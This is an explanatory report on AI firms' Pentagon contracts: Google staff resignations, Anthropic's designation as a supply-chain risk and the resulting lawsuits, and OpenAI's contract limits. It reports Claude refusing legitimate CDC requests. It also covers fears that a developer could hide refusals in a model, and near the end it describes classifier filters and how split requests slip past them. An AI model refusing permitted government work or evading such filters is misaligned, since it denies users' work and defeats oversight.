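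Google announced its agreement before the end of April. It told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the military. The 2018 letter had thousands of signatures. By early May this one had about 1,000, according to a DeepMind researcher quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*.

Employees had less power by then, partly because of layoffs. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, said that cost-cutting had weakened tech workers and that companies hoped AI might replace some of their engineers. She also said that Google had learned from Maven and shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. According to the DeepMind researcher, many staff did not know about the deal.

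Refusing had also become riskier for Google. It lost one contract when it left Maven, but in 2026 the Pentagon had just labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk for rejecting similar terms. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted, so the Pentagon could get comparable models elsewhere.

The technology also made protest harder. Engineers could refuse to join Maven because it was a separate project, but almost anyone who improves Gemini, Google's main AI model, may be improving a military system. The DeepMind researcher complained that "the things I've pushed to improve might be used in very different ways". An employee who doesn't want to contribute to military work may have to leave.

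Several Google employees resigned over the company's military contracts. A director left in June over the Pentagon contracts, saying that management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*). Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had worked on electrical grids, left in October because of Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. She told Biddle that she could not stay at a company that was going to help kill people (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). The BBC spoke to other DeepMind workers who had recently resigned (Slashdot, 2026, *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military*).

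Before he left, Turner urged Google's leaders to create a review body for government AI contracts and suggested that Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, lead it. By Turner's account, Dean did not champion the idea. Turner then wrote to Hassabis, who told him to send the proposal to two senior policy staff. They had not acted on it when Google signed. Hassabis and Dean had pledged in 2018 not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Dean has since left Google, though Turner notes that no public information connects his departure to the Pentagon.

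Turner believes Dean could have stopped the deal. This is one participant's view, and it may overstate what any scientist could do once Google's leadership had decided.

Opposition had more effect at OpenAI, where it coincided with a customer boycott of ChatGPT. At least one senior employee resigned. Altman apologized for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. OpenAI says it then held listening sessions with staff while writing its July 2026 principles. Staff and customers seem to have changed some of the terms, but OpenAI kept the contract.

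DeepMind's British staff are now seeking more lasting power through a union. They voted in May to unionize over the military contracts, according to Fortune's *DeepMind* news page. Talks with the company about voluntary recognition went badly, and on November 12 two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body, to trigger a formal ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) put the number of eligible staff at about 1,000. In *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, Steinhorn (2026) put it at 1,200 in December and expected the vote soon.

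The organizers want the right to refuse, on ethical grounds, to work on projects such as technology that could help a military automate killing. Their concerns go beyond the Pentagon, and much of the anger began with Israel's use of Google's technology in Gaza. A right to refuse would have been very useful to someone assigned to Maven, but it would be harder to use against a contract for Gemini unless the union could also negotiate over whom Google sells the model to.

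### Employees who support the work

Staff who favor military contracts have said much less in public, so the case for the contracts comes mainly from executives. Some executives have not only sold software to the military but also taken roles in it. The Army swore in Meta's Andrew Bosworth, Palantir's Shyam Sankar and two executives who had worked at OpenAI, Bob McGrew and Kevin Weil, as members of an innovation corps meant to modernize its technology.

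The main argument for military work is that elected governments should make military decisions, and that a company's engineers have no mandate to overrule them. Amodei generally accepts this, though he refuses two uses. OpenAI adds that AI may help people use force more precisely and with fewer mistakes. On this view, an engineer who withholds a better tool could be responsible for some of the deaths it would have prevented.

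Opponents answer that voters can't supervise what is hidden from them, and that the law has not caught up with what AI makes possible. Amodei points out that agencies can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine these into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Some OpenAI employees are backing Guardrails Alliance, a political action committee that campaigns for stronger AI regulation.

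It is unclear how many employees hold either view. Google says it has listened to DeepMind staff who oppose the union, but someone can oppose a union without supporting the Pentagon contract. The 1,000 people who signed the April letter are a small share of Google's workforce, but many of their colleagues had never heard of the letter, so not signing it can't be counted as support.

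## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026 and then removed the company's Claude models from military systems. Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had accepted both limits for about two years. Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a judge in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech, but in September an appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the exclusion of Claude under a different law.

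### The demand for "any lawful use" terms

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon said Anthropic would first have to remove all its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". The fullest account of the talks is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Judge Rita Lin, who wrote it, had the emails between the two sides, and most of the facts in her account are undisputed.

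By January 2026, Anthropic had already relaxed its usage policy for military work to allow foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. During the talks, it agreed to give up most of the remaining restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on "lethal autonomous warfare". The second ban would stop the military from building a system in which Claude picks a target, decides that the target meets the conditions for attack and launches the strike.

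Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not directly see how the military used Claude.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language from December 4 to March 4. Lin described these negotiations as consistently respectful. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it decided Anthropic was the wrong choice.

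On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand a general rule by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The order appeared in a memorandum on AI strategy, under a heading that included the words "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Making an exception for Anthropic would now have meant departing from his order.

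The argument became public that month. Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI within democracies, and in February he discussed the subject with the New York Times. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". In their emails, Michael and Amodei both complained about the "noise" in the press.

### The ultimatum

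Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to an Anthropic executive who was there, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He added that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which would ever hold a veto over the Pentagon. He did not describe Claude as unsafe or insecure. The government did not dispute the executive's account.

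Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses", and made two threats. The Pentagon could designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the military, the military's partners and every other agency. Or it could invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

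These threats are hard to reconcile. A customer that seriously feared sabotage by a supplier would hardly want to force that supplier to keep providing software, although the military could in principle need Claude and distrust the company that makes it. Lin later treated the second threat as evidence that the first was not sincere.

Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

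President Trump responded on social media at 3:47 p.m. the next day, just over an hour before the deadline. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately. Agencies that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, would have six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during that period.

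Hegseth posted his own order about an hour later. He accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and directed the Pentagon to designate it a supply-chain risk. He declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this ban would have forced Amazon, which is Anthropic's largest investor and sells cloud computing to the Pentagon, to choose between the two. Meanwhile, Anthropic was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the military.

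Civilian agencies obeyed quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and others followed within a week. State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a pending request to use Claude.

### The March designation

The formal paperwork came after the announcement. On March 2 Michael signed a four-page memorandum, the only analysis in the government's record of why Anthropic was dangerous. He wrote that the risk had grown in stages:

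1. Anthropic insisted on terms that limited the Pentagon more than the law does.
2. It asked for what Michael called an "approval role" in operational decisions.
3. It used the negotiations for publicity and became "increasingly hostile" in the press.
4. Its leaders questioned a use of Claude during active military operations.

Hegseth made the designation the next day. He relied on Section 3252 of the military's procurement code, which dates to the 2011 defense authorization act, and on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Because he used two laws, the dispute later went to two courts. A designation under either law bars a company from supplying certain sensitive systems, directly or as a subcontractor. Neither law lets Hegseth forbid contractors to do unrelated business with the company, and the government later conceded that he had no authority for that part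 of his post.

Anthropic received the notices on March 4. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier he had described the company as a hostile party and an unacceptable threat. Lin found the two positions "difficult to square", which seems right. Michael may have still wanted a deal and used the designation as leverage, but that would not support the Pentagon's argument that it needed the designation for security.

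The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems. Lin dates the order to March 5, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion, dates it to March 6.

### The case for the Pentagon

The Pentagon argues that elected government, not a supplier, should decide how the military can use AI. Voters elect the president and Congress, but not Amodei. Congress writes the laws on surveillance and war, and courts can stop the military from breaking them. If a supplier can add its own prohibitions, a few executives can forbid what Congress has allowed, and another company's executives can forbid something else.

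The military can tolerate such prohibitions in software it rarely uses, but they matter more in a system that commanders depend on. Michael said that at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to one of its limits. He gave this account after the lawsuit began. If it is accurate, an officer who needed Claude for something close to a forbidden use might have had to wait for the company's approval.

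Michael's memorandum made the most alarming claim, that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that a model does not change once it is on military systems, and that the company cannot access, alter or shut it down. The government offered no rebuttal and stopped making the claim.

The government fell back on a more modest worry about future models. Because nobody can fully inspect what training has done to a model, Anthropic could build its moral views into the next version of Claude, and the Pentagon might discover this only when the model refused an order. At the appeals court's hearing in May, two of the three judges took this worry seriously. "This is a fundamental black box," Judge Neomi Rao said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

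The government could point to two incidents. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). An Anthropic executive also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, in a conversation with a Pentagon software supplier. Neither incident is strong evidence that Anthropic planned to obstruct anyone. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to the use of Claude in the operation. But the CDC refusals do show that Claude can refuse a legitimate government task when nobody intends it to.

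Pentagon spokesperson Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, WFMD reported. If so, a promise to avoid both should barely constrain the department. The best counterargument is that someone still has to interpret the promise. Anthropic might consider a program mass surveillance when government lawyers regard it as ordinary analysis of purchased data, and the Pentagon did not want to argue the point with a supplier.

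Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, the only outsider to file a brief supporting the Pentagon in the appeals court, thinks critics overlook this uncertainty. Thayer (2026) wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business", but that the military must be able to demand more from a vendor its missions depend on.

### The case for Anthropic

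Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. On surveillance, it argued that obeying the law is not enough because AI makes possible things that "existing law was not written to address", such as studying everyone in the data that agencies already buy. It also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mostly on engineering grounds. Language models make mistakes and can behave in ways their developers did not plan, which is riskier when they act without supervision. Anthropic had tested Claude and did not believe it could reliably choose and attack targets, a task in which one mistake could kill people. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and were not an attempt to second-guess the military.

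A manufacturer is well placed to make the engineering argument because it knows more than the customer about where its product fails. But that doesn't mean it should have the last word, since the Pentagon can run its own tests, and its directive on autonomous weapons already requires realistic testing. The surveillance argument is partly political. Anthropic wanted its contract to fill a gap in the law until Congress acted, and anyone who thinks only Congress should fill that gap will side with the Pentagon.

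Anthropic's third argument does not depend on whether the two limits were wise. The Pentagon could have declined to buy Claude, and Amodei had offered to help it stop using Claude. The government instead labeled an American company a danger to national security, barred it from civilian agencies as well, and tried to cut it off from its business partners. Anthropic said the government did this because the company had publicly criticized the administration.

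Over 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue. The government replied that the company's revenue had kept growing in the spring, but by then Lin had blocked most of the measures.

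The government's behavior before and after the designation also helped Anthropic. The Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, when both limits were already in place. In April, a month after the designation, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, Anthropic's new model with strong cybersecurity skills. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it.

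### Why the case went to two courts

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because no single court could hear all of its claims. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review an exclusion under FASCSA. Anthropic had to challenge everything else in an ordinary trial court, and it chose one in San Francisco.

| | Judge Lin, Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
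|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | Trump's order to all agencies, Hegseth's post and the Section 3252 designation | The FASCSA exclusion |
| Who can pose a supply-chain risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | The same, or extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| When the supplier hears about it | The law does not require advance notice | The law requires advance notice, except in urgent cases |
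| First ruling | Blocked the measures on March 26 | Refused to suspend the exclusion on April 8 |
| Final ruling | For Anthropic on most claims, August 27 | For the Pentagon, 2 to 1, September 25 |

The spring rulings were already mixed. Lin's preliminary injunction restored the situation as it stood before February 27, but it did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from switching to other suppliers. Two weeks later, the D.C. Circuit left the FASCSA exclusion in force while it considered the case.

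Courts decide an emergency request of this kind partly by weighing who would suffer more from a wrong decision in the meantime. The three judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against "judicial management of how, and through whom" the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, was on the panel that issued this order.

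### Lin's final ruling

Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit the definition of a supply-chain risk in Section 3252. Congress wrote that law out of concern about counterfeit parts and malicious code, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions describe the threat as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile elements. Lin read the law as covering secret acts, but Anthropic had stated its terms openly and refused to change them. She wrote that a vendor does not become a potential adversary whenever it "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms".

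The judge gave the Pentagon considerable deference but found that it had exercised very little judgment. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic differed only in that the Pentagon did not trust it. Hegseth was also supposed to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work, but his letters to the committees did not discuss them.

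On the speech claim, Lin had to decide whether Anthropic's public statements were a substantial motive for the government's actions. If they were, the government had to prove that it would have acted the same way without them. Lin pointed to the posts about "rhetoric" and "ideology", and above all to Michael's memorandum, which listed hostility in the press among the reasons for the designation. She concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of the company.

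Lin also ruled that the government should have warned Anthropic before acting. With notice, Anthropic could have explained that it had no way to switch Claude off, and the Pentagon might have noticed its mistake. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier in favor of Hesai, a company that the Pentagon had publicly labeled a "Chinese military company". An urgent threat can justify acting first, but Lin saw no evidence of one.

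The government won on a few points, including Anthropic's claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers. Lin repeated that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI vendor it likes, but she objected to everything it had done beyond that.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling and the dissent

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of the three D.C. Circuit judges found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision under FASCSA. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, gave three reasons. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude. Those restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". And a recent dispute over whether the contract barred using Claude in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed.

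The last of these is apparently the incident that Lin had dismissed as an executive's question with no consequences. The majority mainly asked whether the Pentagon could reasonably be uncertain about Claude, which is much easier to show than that Anthropic had done something wrong.

The wording of FASCSA made this approach possible. Because the law refers to "any person", the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. "Manipulate" is also broader than "subvert", so a company might manipulate a product by training it to refuse certain tasks, even openly and with good intentions.

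Henderson disagreed with this reading. She took the law to cover suppliers that might sabotage a product, steal data from it or similarly tamper with it, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. In her view, the law's history concerns hostile states, not contractors that openly enforce their own terms. Since she thought the Pentagon had no authority under FASCSA to exclude Anthropic, she did not need to decide whether it had also violated the First Amendment.

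Her reading seems closer to what Congress intended. "Manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and judges often interpret a general word by the words around it. The majority's reading is also very broad, because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to the opposite conclusion. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which had supported Anthropic in court, called the result "troubling" for contractors.

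Still, the majority's reading had support in the text. Congress wrote "an adversary" in the older law and "any person" in the newer one, and judges usually assume that Congress means something different when it uses different words.

The majority also rejected the claim that Anthropic had no fair chance to respond. FASCSA lets the secretary delay notice when there is an urgent threat, and the Pentagon had told Anthropic promptly and then let it contest the decision. Anthropic asked for reconsideration, and by early June the Pentagon had decided to keep the exclusion in place. The Pentagon's six-month phase-out seems inconsistent with its claim of urgency, although it could have needed to stop new purchases quickly while taking longer to replace the old ones.

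### The disagreement about speech

The same First Amendment applies in both courts, so different statutes can't explain why they disagreed about retaliation. The courts also used similar legal tests, although Lin put more of the burden on the government once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive.

Katsas accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion hurt the company, but saw "no causal connection between the two". His reasoning, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), rests on the order of events. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract even though the company had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and it kept negotiating after Amodei published the essay in January. It acted only when Anthropic rejected a term the Pentagon considered essential. Katsas conceded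 that Hegseth's post was full of insults, but said its subject was the refusal.

Lin drew the opposite conclusion from much of the same evidence. The government's record contained no mention of a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers, and the punishment came the day after Amodei's public statement. She thought the continuing negotiations showed that the government was trying to make a deal in private while punishing Anthropic in public.

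The timing can't show whether the refusal or the speech led to the designation, because Amodei's statement of February 26 was both. Hegseth's ultimatum is good evidence for Katsas's view, since Hegseth threatened on February 24 to punish Anthropic if it rejected the term and then did so. The designation would have been very unlikely that week if the company had said yes.

Michael's memorandum supports Lin's view, because he wrote that Anthropic's behavior in the press had increased the risk. Lin also noticed a problem with the government's later argument. Its lawyers told her they feared Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of what the contract allowed. If so, signing the contract would not have removed the danger, and Anthropic's refusal can't be the whole reason for the designation.

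Both motives were probably at work. The refusal seems to have triggered the government's response, while anger at Anthropic's public stance helps explain why it was so harsh. This would also make the two outcomes less contradictory than they look. Lin was judging Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's attempt to isolate the company, which are hard to explain as a dispute over one contract, while the D.C. Circuit was considering only the exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain.

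### The request for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the three judges to reconsider their ruling, or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues that the majority gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of "hostility or bad motive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that the ruling conflicts with Lin's and with earlier Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit decisions.

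On November 20, with no decision yet announced, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but the disagreement with Lin gives the judges another reason to reconsider the case. No decision had been reported by early December.

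The government appealed Lin's March injunction in April, and both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. No appeal of her August ruling seems to have been reported.

### The removal of Claude

Lin's rulings never required the Pentagon to keep using Claude. After the designation, the Pentagon ended its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its networks and told its other contractors not to give Anthropic subcontracts, according to the Clearinghouse's case record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

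In May 2026, while both lawsuits were pending, the Pentagon made agreements with eight other AI and technology companies. Under Hegseth's January order, their contracts presumably include "any lawful use" terms. The agreements took away much of Anthropic's bargaining power, since the military could now get a frontier model without accepting the company's limits. They also support one of Lin's points. If the Pentagon could replace Claude by signing with competitors, it is less clear why it also needed to declare Anthropic a security risk.

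Replacing Claude still took longer than the planned 180 days, which ran out around the beginning of September. Later that month the move was about 90% complete, and Michael expected it to be finished by the end of the month. In October the BBC reported that the military had kept using Claude past the deadline, but that the Pentagon said it had now "ceased the use of Anthropic products", including in the Maven Smart System. The military had therefore used Claude for about six months after its leaders called Anthropic an unacceptable threat, during a war with Iran.

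Part of the delay was probably practical, because the Pentagon had to test and approve each replacement before using it on classified networks. As early as March, Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon was contradicting itself by forbidding contractors to use Claude while requiring Anthropic to keep supplying it.

If the full D.C. Circuit rules for Anthropic, the company could again compete for Pentagon contracts and work as a subcontractor on sensitive systems. The Pentagon could still buy from other companies.

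## What control do the companies keep over military use?

The companies keep some control over how the military uses their models, but less than they imply in their announcements. A company can write limits into the contract, train the model to refuse some requests, add filters, choose which computers the model runs on, send its own engineers and, as a last resort, withdraw. Most of these measures work only if the company knows what the military is doing, and it may not know if the model runs on a classified network.

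OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon is the best to examine because OpenAI published some of its wording and The Intercept later obtained a redacted amendment.

### OpenAI's promises and its contract

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the company's agreement with the Pentagon late on February 27, 2026, hours after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to cut off Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026) reported his claim that the deal reflected OpenAI's principles, which prohibit domestic mass surveillance and require "human responsibility for the use of force".

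The next day OpenAI published its own account, *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which lists three uses the company refuses and quotes the contract terms that are supposed to prevent them.

| Use that OpenAI refuses | Contract wording | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information; from March 2, no intentional domestic surveillance | Monitoring that affects Americans unintentionally |
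| Directing autonomous weapons | The model will not "independently direct" them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | Weapons for which no rule requires human control |
| High-stakes automated decisions | The model will not take over decisions that need a person's approval under the same rules | Decisions that no rule reserves for a person |

OpenAI's promises are absolute, but most of the contract wording depends on what other rules require. The contract begins by letting the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", the standard Anthropic had refused.

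The weapons clause may prohibit very little. A weapon that chooses its own targets can comply with Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon could argue that the clause doesn't cover such a weapon. OpenAI says it is confident that its models won't power these weapons, but it has to rely mainly on its technical safeguards for that.

The surveillance clause caused more trouble. Much of the worry was about data the government can already obtain legally, such as commercial records of people's movements. Fortune (2026) reported that some legal and policy experts saw a possible gap in the law, so a promise to obey the law might not prevent the surveillance people feared.

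On March 2, OpenAI announced additional wording that bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The wording specifically covers "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that the two sides had agreed on the language but had not formally signed it. In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) still asked whether OpenAI's terms had changed between February 28 and May 1.

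The addition is an improvement because it covers the purchased data that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had warned about, but it forbids only "deliberate" tracking. If analysts used a model to search phone records from a foreign port for a smuggler's contacts, and the results included hundreds of American tourists, the Pentagon could say it hadn't deliberately tracked any of them. The published wording doesn't settle what the Pentagon may do with their records.

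OpenAI also said on March 2 that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would not use its services under this agreement. This limits who the customer is, and OpenAI can lift the limit by signing a new agreement. It also doesn't seem to cover Cyber Command, which is a military command, not an intelligence agency. Poulson notes that OpenAI's training contract with Cyber Command was active at the time. Paul Nakasone, an OpenAI board member, used to run both Cyber Command and the NSA.

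A company's rules may not apply if the military gets the model from another company. TechRadar reports that, according to several OpenAI employees, the Pentagon used OpenAI's models in 2023, when OpenAI still banned military use. The Pentagon got them through Microsoft, which had a license to the technology and sold it through its Azure cloud service under different policies.

### Limits that depend on the law

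A contract can require the Pentagon to follow the law, or it can forbid certain uses even if they are legal. The difference matters most when the law allows a lot or is about to change.

Suppose a Pentagon office buys phone location records for everyone who attended a protest in Ohio and wants to use a model to work out where those people live, and government lawyers think the purchase is legal. If the contract only requires the office to obey the law, the office can go ahead without the consent of the model's developer. It would have to stop if Congress banned such purchases, but if a later Congress repealed the ban, it could start again, still without the developer's consent.

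If the contract instead forbids tracking Americans with purchased data, the office can't use the model for such tracking, even if Congress expressly authorizes the practice. The limit can be removed only if the company agrees to change the contract.

OpenAI claims to have something in between. It says its contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so the Pentagon must keep meeting today's standards even if the government later relaxes them. This could matter soon because the Pentagon is overdue to replace Directive 3000.09. If the new version dropped the requirement for realistic testing, OpenAI could insist that the Pentagon follow the old version.

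The published wording only partly supports OpenAI's claim that the contract keeps today's rules in place. The sentence about testing cites the directive by its date, January 25, 2023. But the sentence about human control refers to whatever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires" without giving a date, so a Pentagon lawyer could read it as meaning the rules in force when the military uses the model. An unpublished clause may settle the question. Even if OpenAI is right, keeping today's rules would not prevent uses that those rules allow.

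Anthropic wanted limits that did not depend on the law, and the Pentagon refused. The March 2 wording on purchased data nonetheless comes close to one of those limits. The Pentagon may have accepted it because its first sentence begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which might let the Pentagon's lawyers treat the passage as a description of existing law. The Pentagon may also have been more willing to compromise with a company it wasn't in a dispute with. OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. Warren asked Hegseth whether any other company had received terms that Anthropic had not, but no answer seems to have been published.

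### What is known about Google and xAI

Much less is known about the other classified agreements. Google's reportedly permits lawful military uses but excludes mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The source for this, Sina's *谷歌与美国防部达成AI合作* (2026), is a Chinese summary of an April report by the Japanese news agency Kyodo. It doesn't quote the contract, so it is unclear whether Google's exclusions are firm limits or depend on existing rules, as OpenAI's weapons clause does.

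xAI agreed to put its Grok models on classified systems a few days before OpenAI's deal. It accepted "any lawful use" terms, and there is no public sign that it asked for limits of its own.

On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. It said the agreements covered "lawful operational use" but did not publish the contracts. It is also unclear whether all eight have the same terms.

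Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* raises the same objection to OpenAI's claim that it has more safeguards than Anthropic had. Neither company's contract is fully public, so outsiders cannot thoroughly compare them.

### Refusals trained into the model

Unlike a contract clause, a developer's training can make a model decline certain requests, even on a network the developer can't see.

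But the model can judge a request only by the text it is given. It may refuse a harmless request that resembles a dangerous one, or help with a forbidden project that the user has split into harmless-looking requests. The developer can also train a military version to refuse less, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov.

The one fairly public test of model refusals went badly for the developer. The government cited in court Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the appeals court agreed that Claude's restrictions had hindered government users. A company that sells to the Pentagon now has a reason to train its models to refuse less.

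### The "minimal refusal rates" documents

In September 2026 The Intercept published documents in which the Pentagon sought an OpenAI model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that would rarely refuse requests. The phrase appears in amendment P00003, which expanded OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement. OpenAI and the Pentagon say that this was a draft and that the final contract doesn't contain the phrase.

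The official account changed over time:

1. On February 6, 2026, OpenAI and the government signed a separate document. It indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version of P00003.
2. The Pentagon later released a copy of P00003 because of The Intercept's lawsuit. The outlet had asked only for final, signed contracts and had told the Pentagon to leave out drafts. None of the documents it received bore a draft marking.
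3. The Intercept asked whether the copy was part of the final agreement. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon said that it was the signed and executed version.
4. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the outlet to disregard that answer. The Pentagon needed more time to look into the matter.
5. Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant to Under Secretary Emil Michael, then contacted The Intercept. He suggested in an interview that there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released papers and the executed contract.

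OpenAI's denial was much firmer than Tiedeman's. Spokesperson Nate Evans said the company "has never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates'". Evans said the document appeared to be an early Pentagon draft, and that OpenAI had rejected the phrase and the Pentagon had agreed to remove it.

Evans's account is plausible. Negotiators often exchange several drafts under the same number, so OpenAI could have signed one version of P00003 on February 6 while the Pentagon released another by mistake. But the Pentagon's lawyer confirmed the document before withdrawing the confirmation, and the Pentagon has not released a clean final version. In the amendment dated February 27, it blacked out the description of the same task, a passage that could settle the dispute if released.

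Evans also said that the Pentagon asked for a lower refusal rate, so the request isn't disputed, but its purpose is less clear. Training a model to accept classified documents, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, would lower its refusal rate. A model that rarely refuses could still turn down the three uses that OpenAI rules out. Because the Pentagon redacted most of the text around the request, outsiders can't tell whether it wanted to reduce unnecessary refusals or remove a safeguard.

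### Filters and control of the servers

OpenAI also relies on filters outside the model, which it calls its "safety stack". The main ones are classifiers, smaller models that monitor the main model's inputs and outputs and can block them. If an analyst asked for the home addresses of everyone on a list, a classifier might stop the request or flag it for a person with the right clearance. Filters are easier to correct than the model's own refusals because the company can update them without retraining the main model.

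A classifier has some of the same weaknesses as a trained refusal. For example, a list of phone identifiers doesn't show whether the owners are American. OpenAI nevertheless says its setup will let it "independently verify" that the military is respecting its limits. A classifier can catch an obvious violation, but it can't verify what an officer does with an answer outside the chat.

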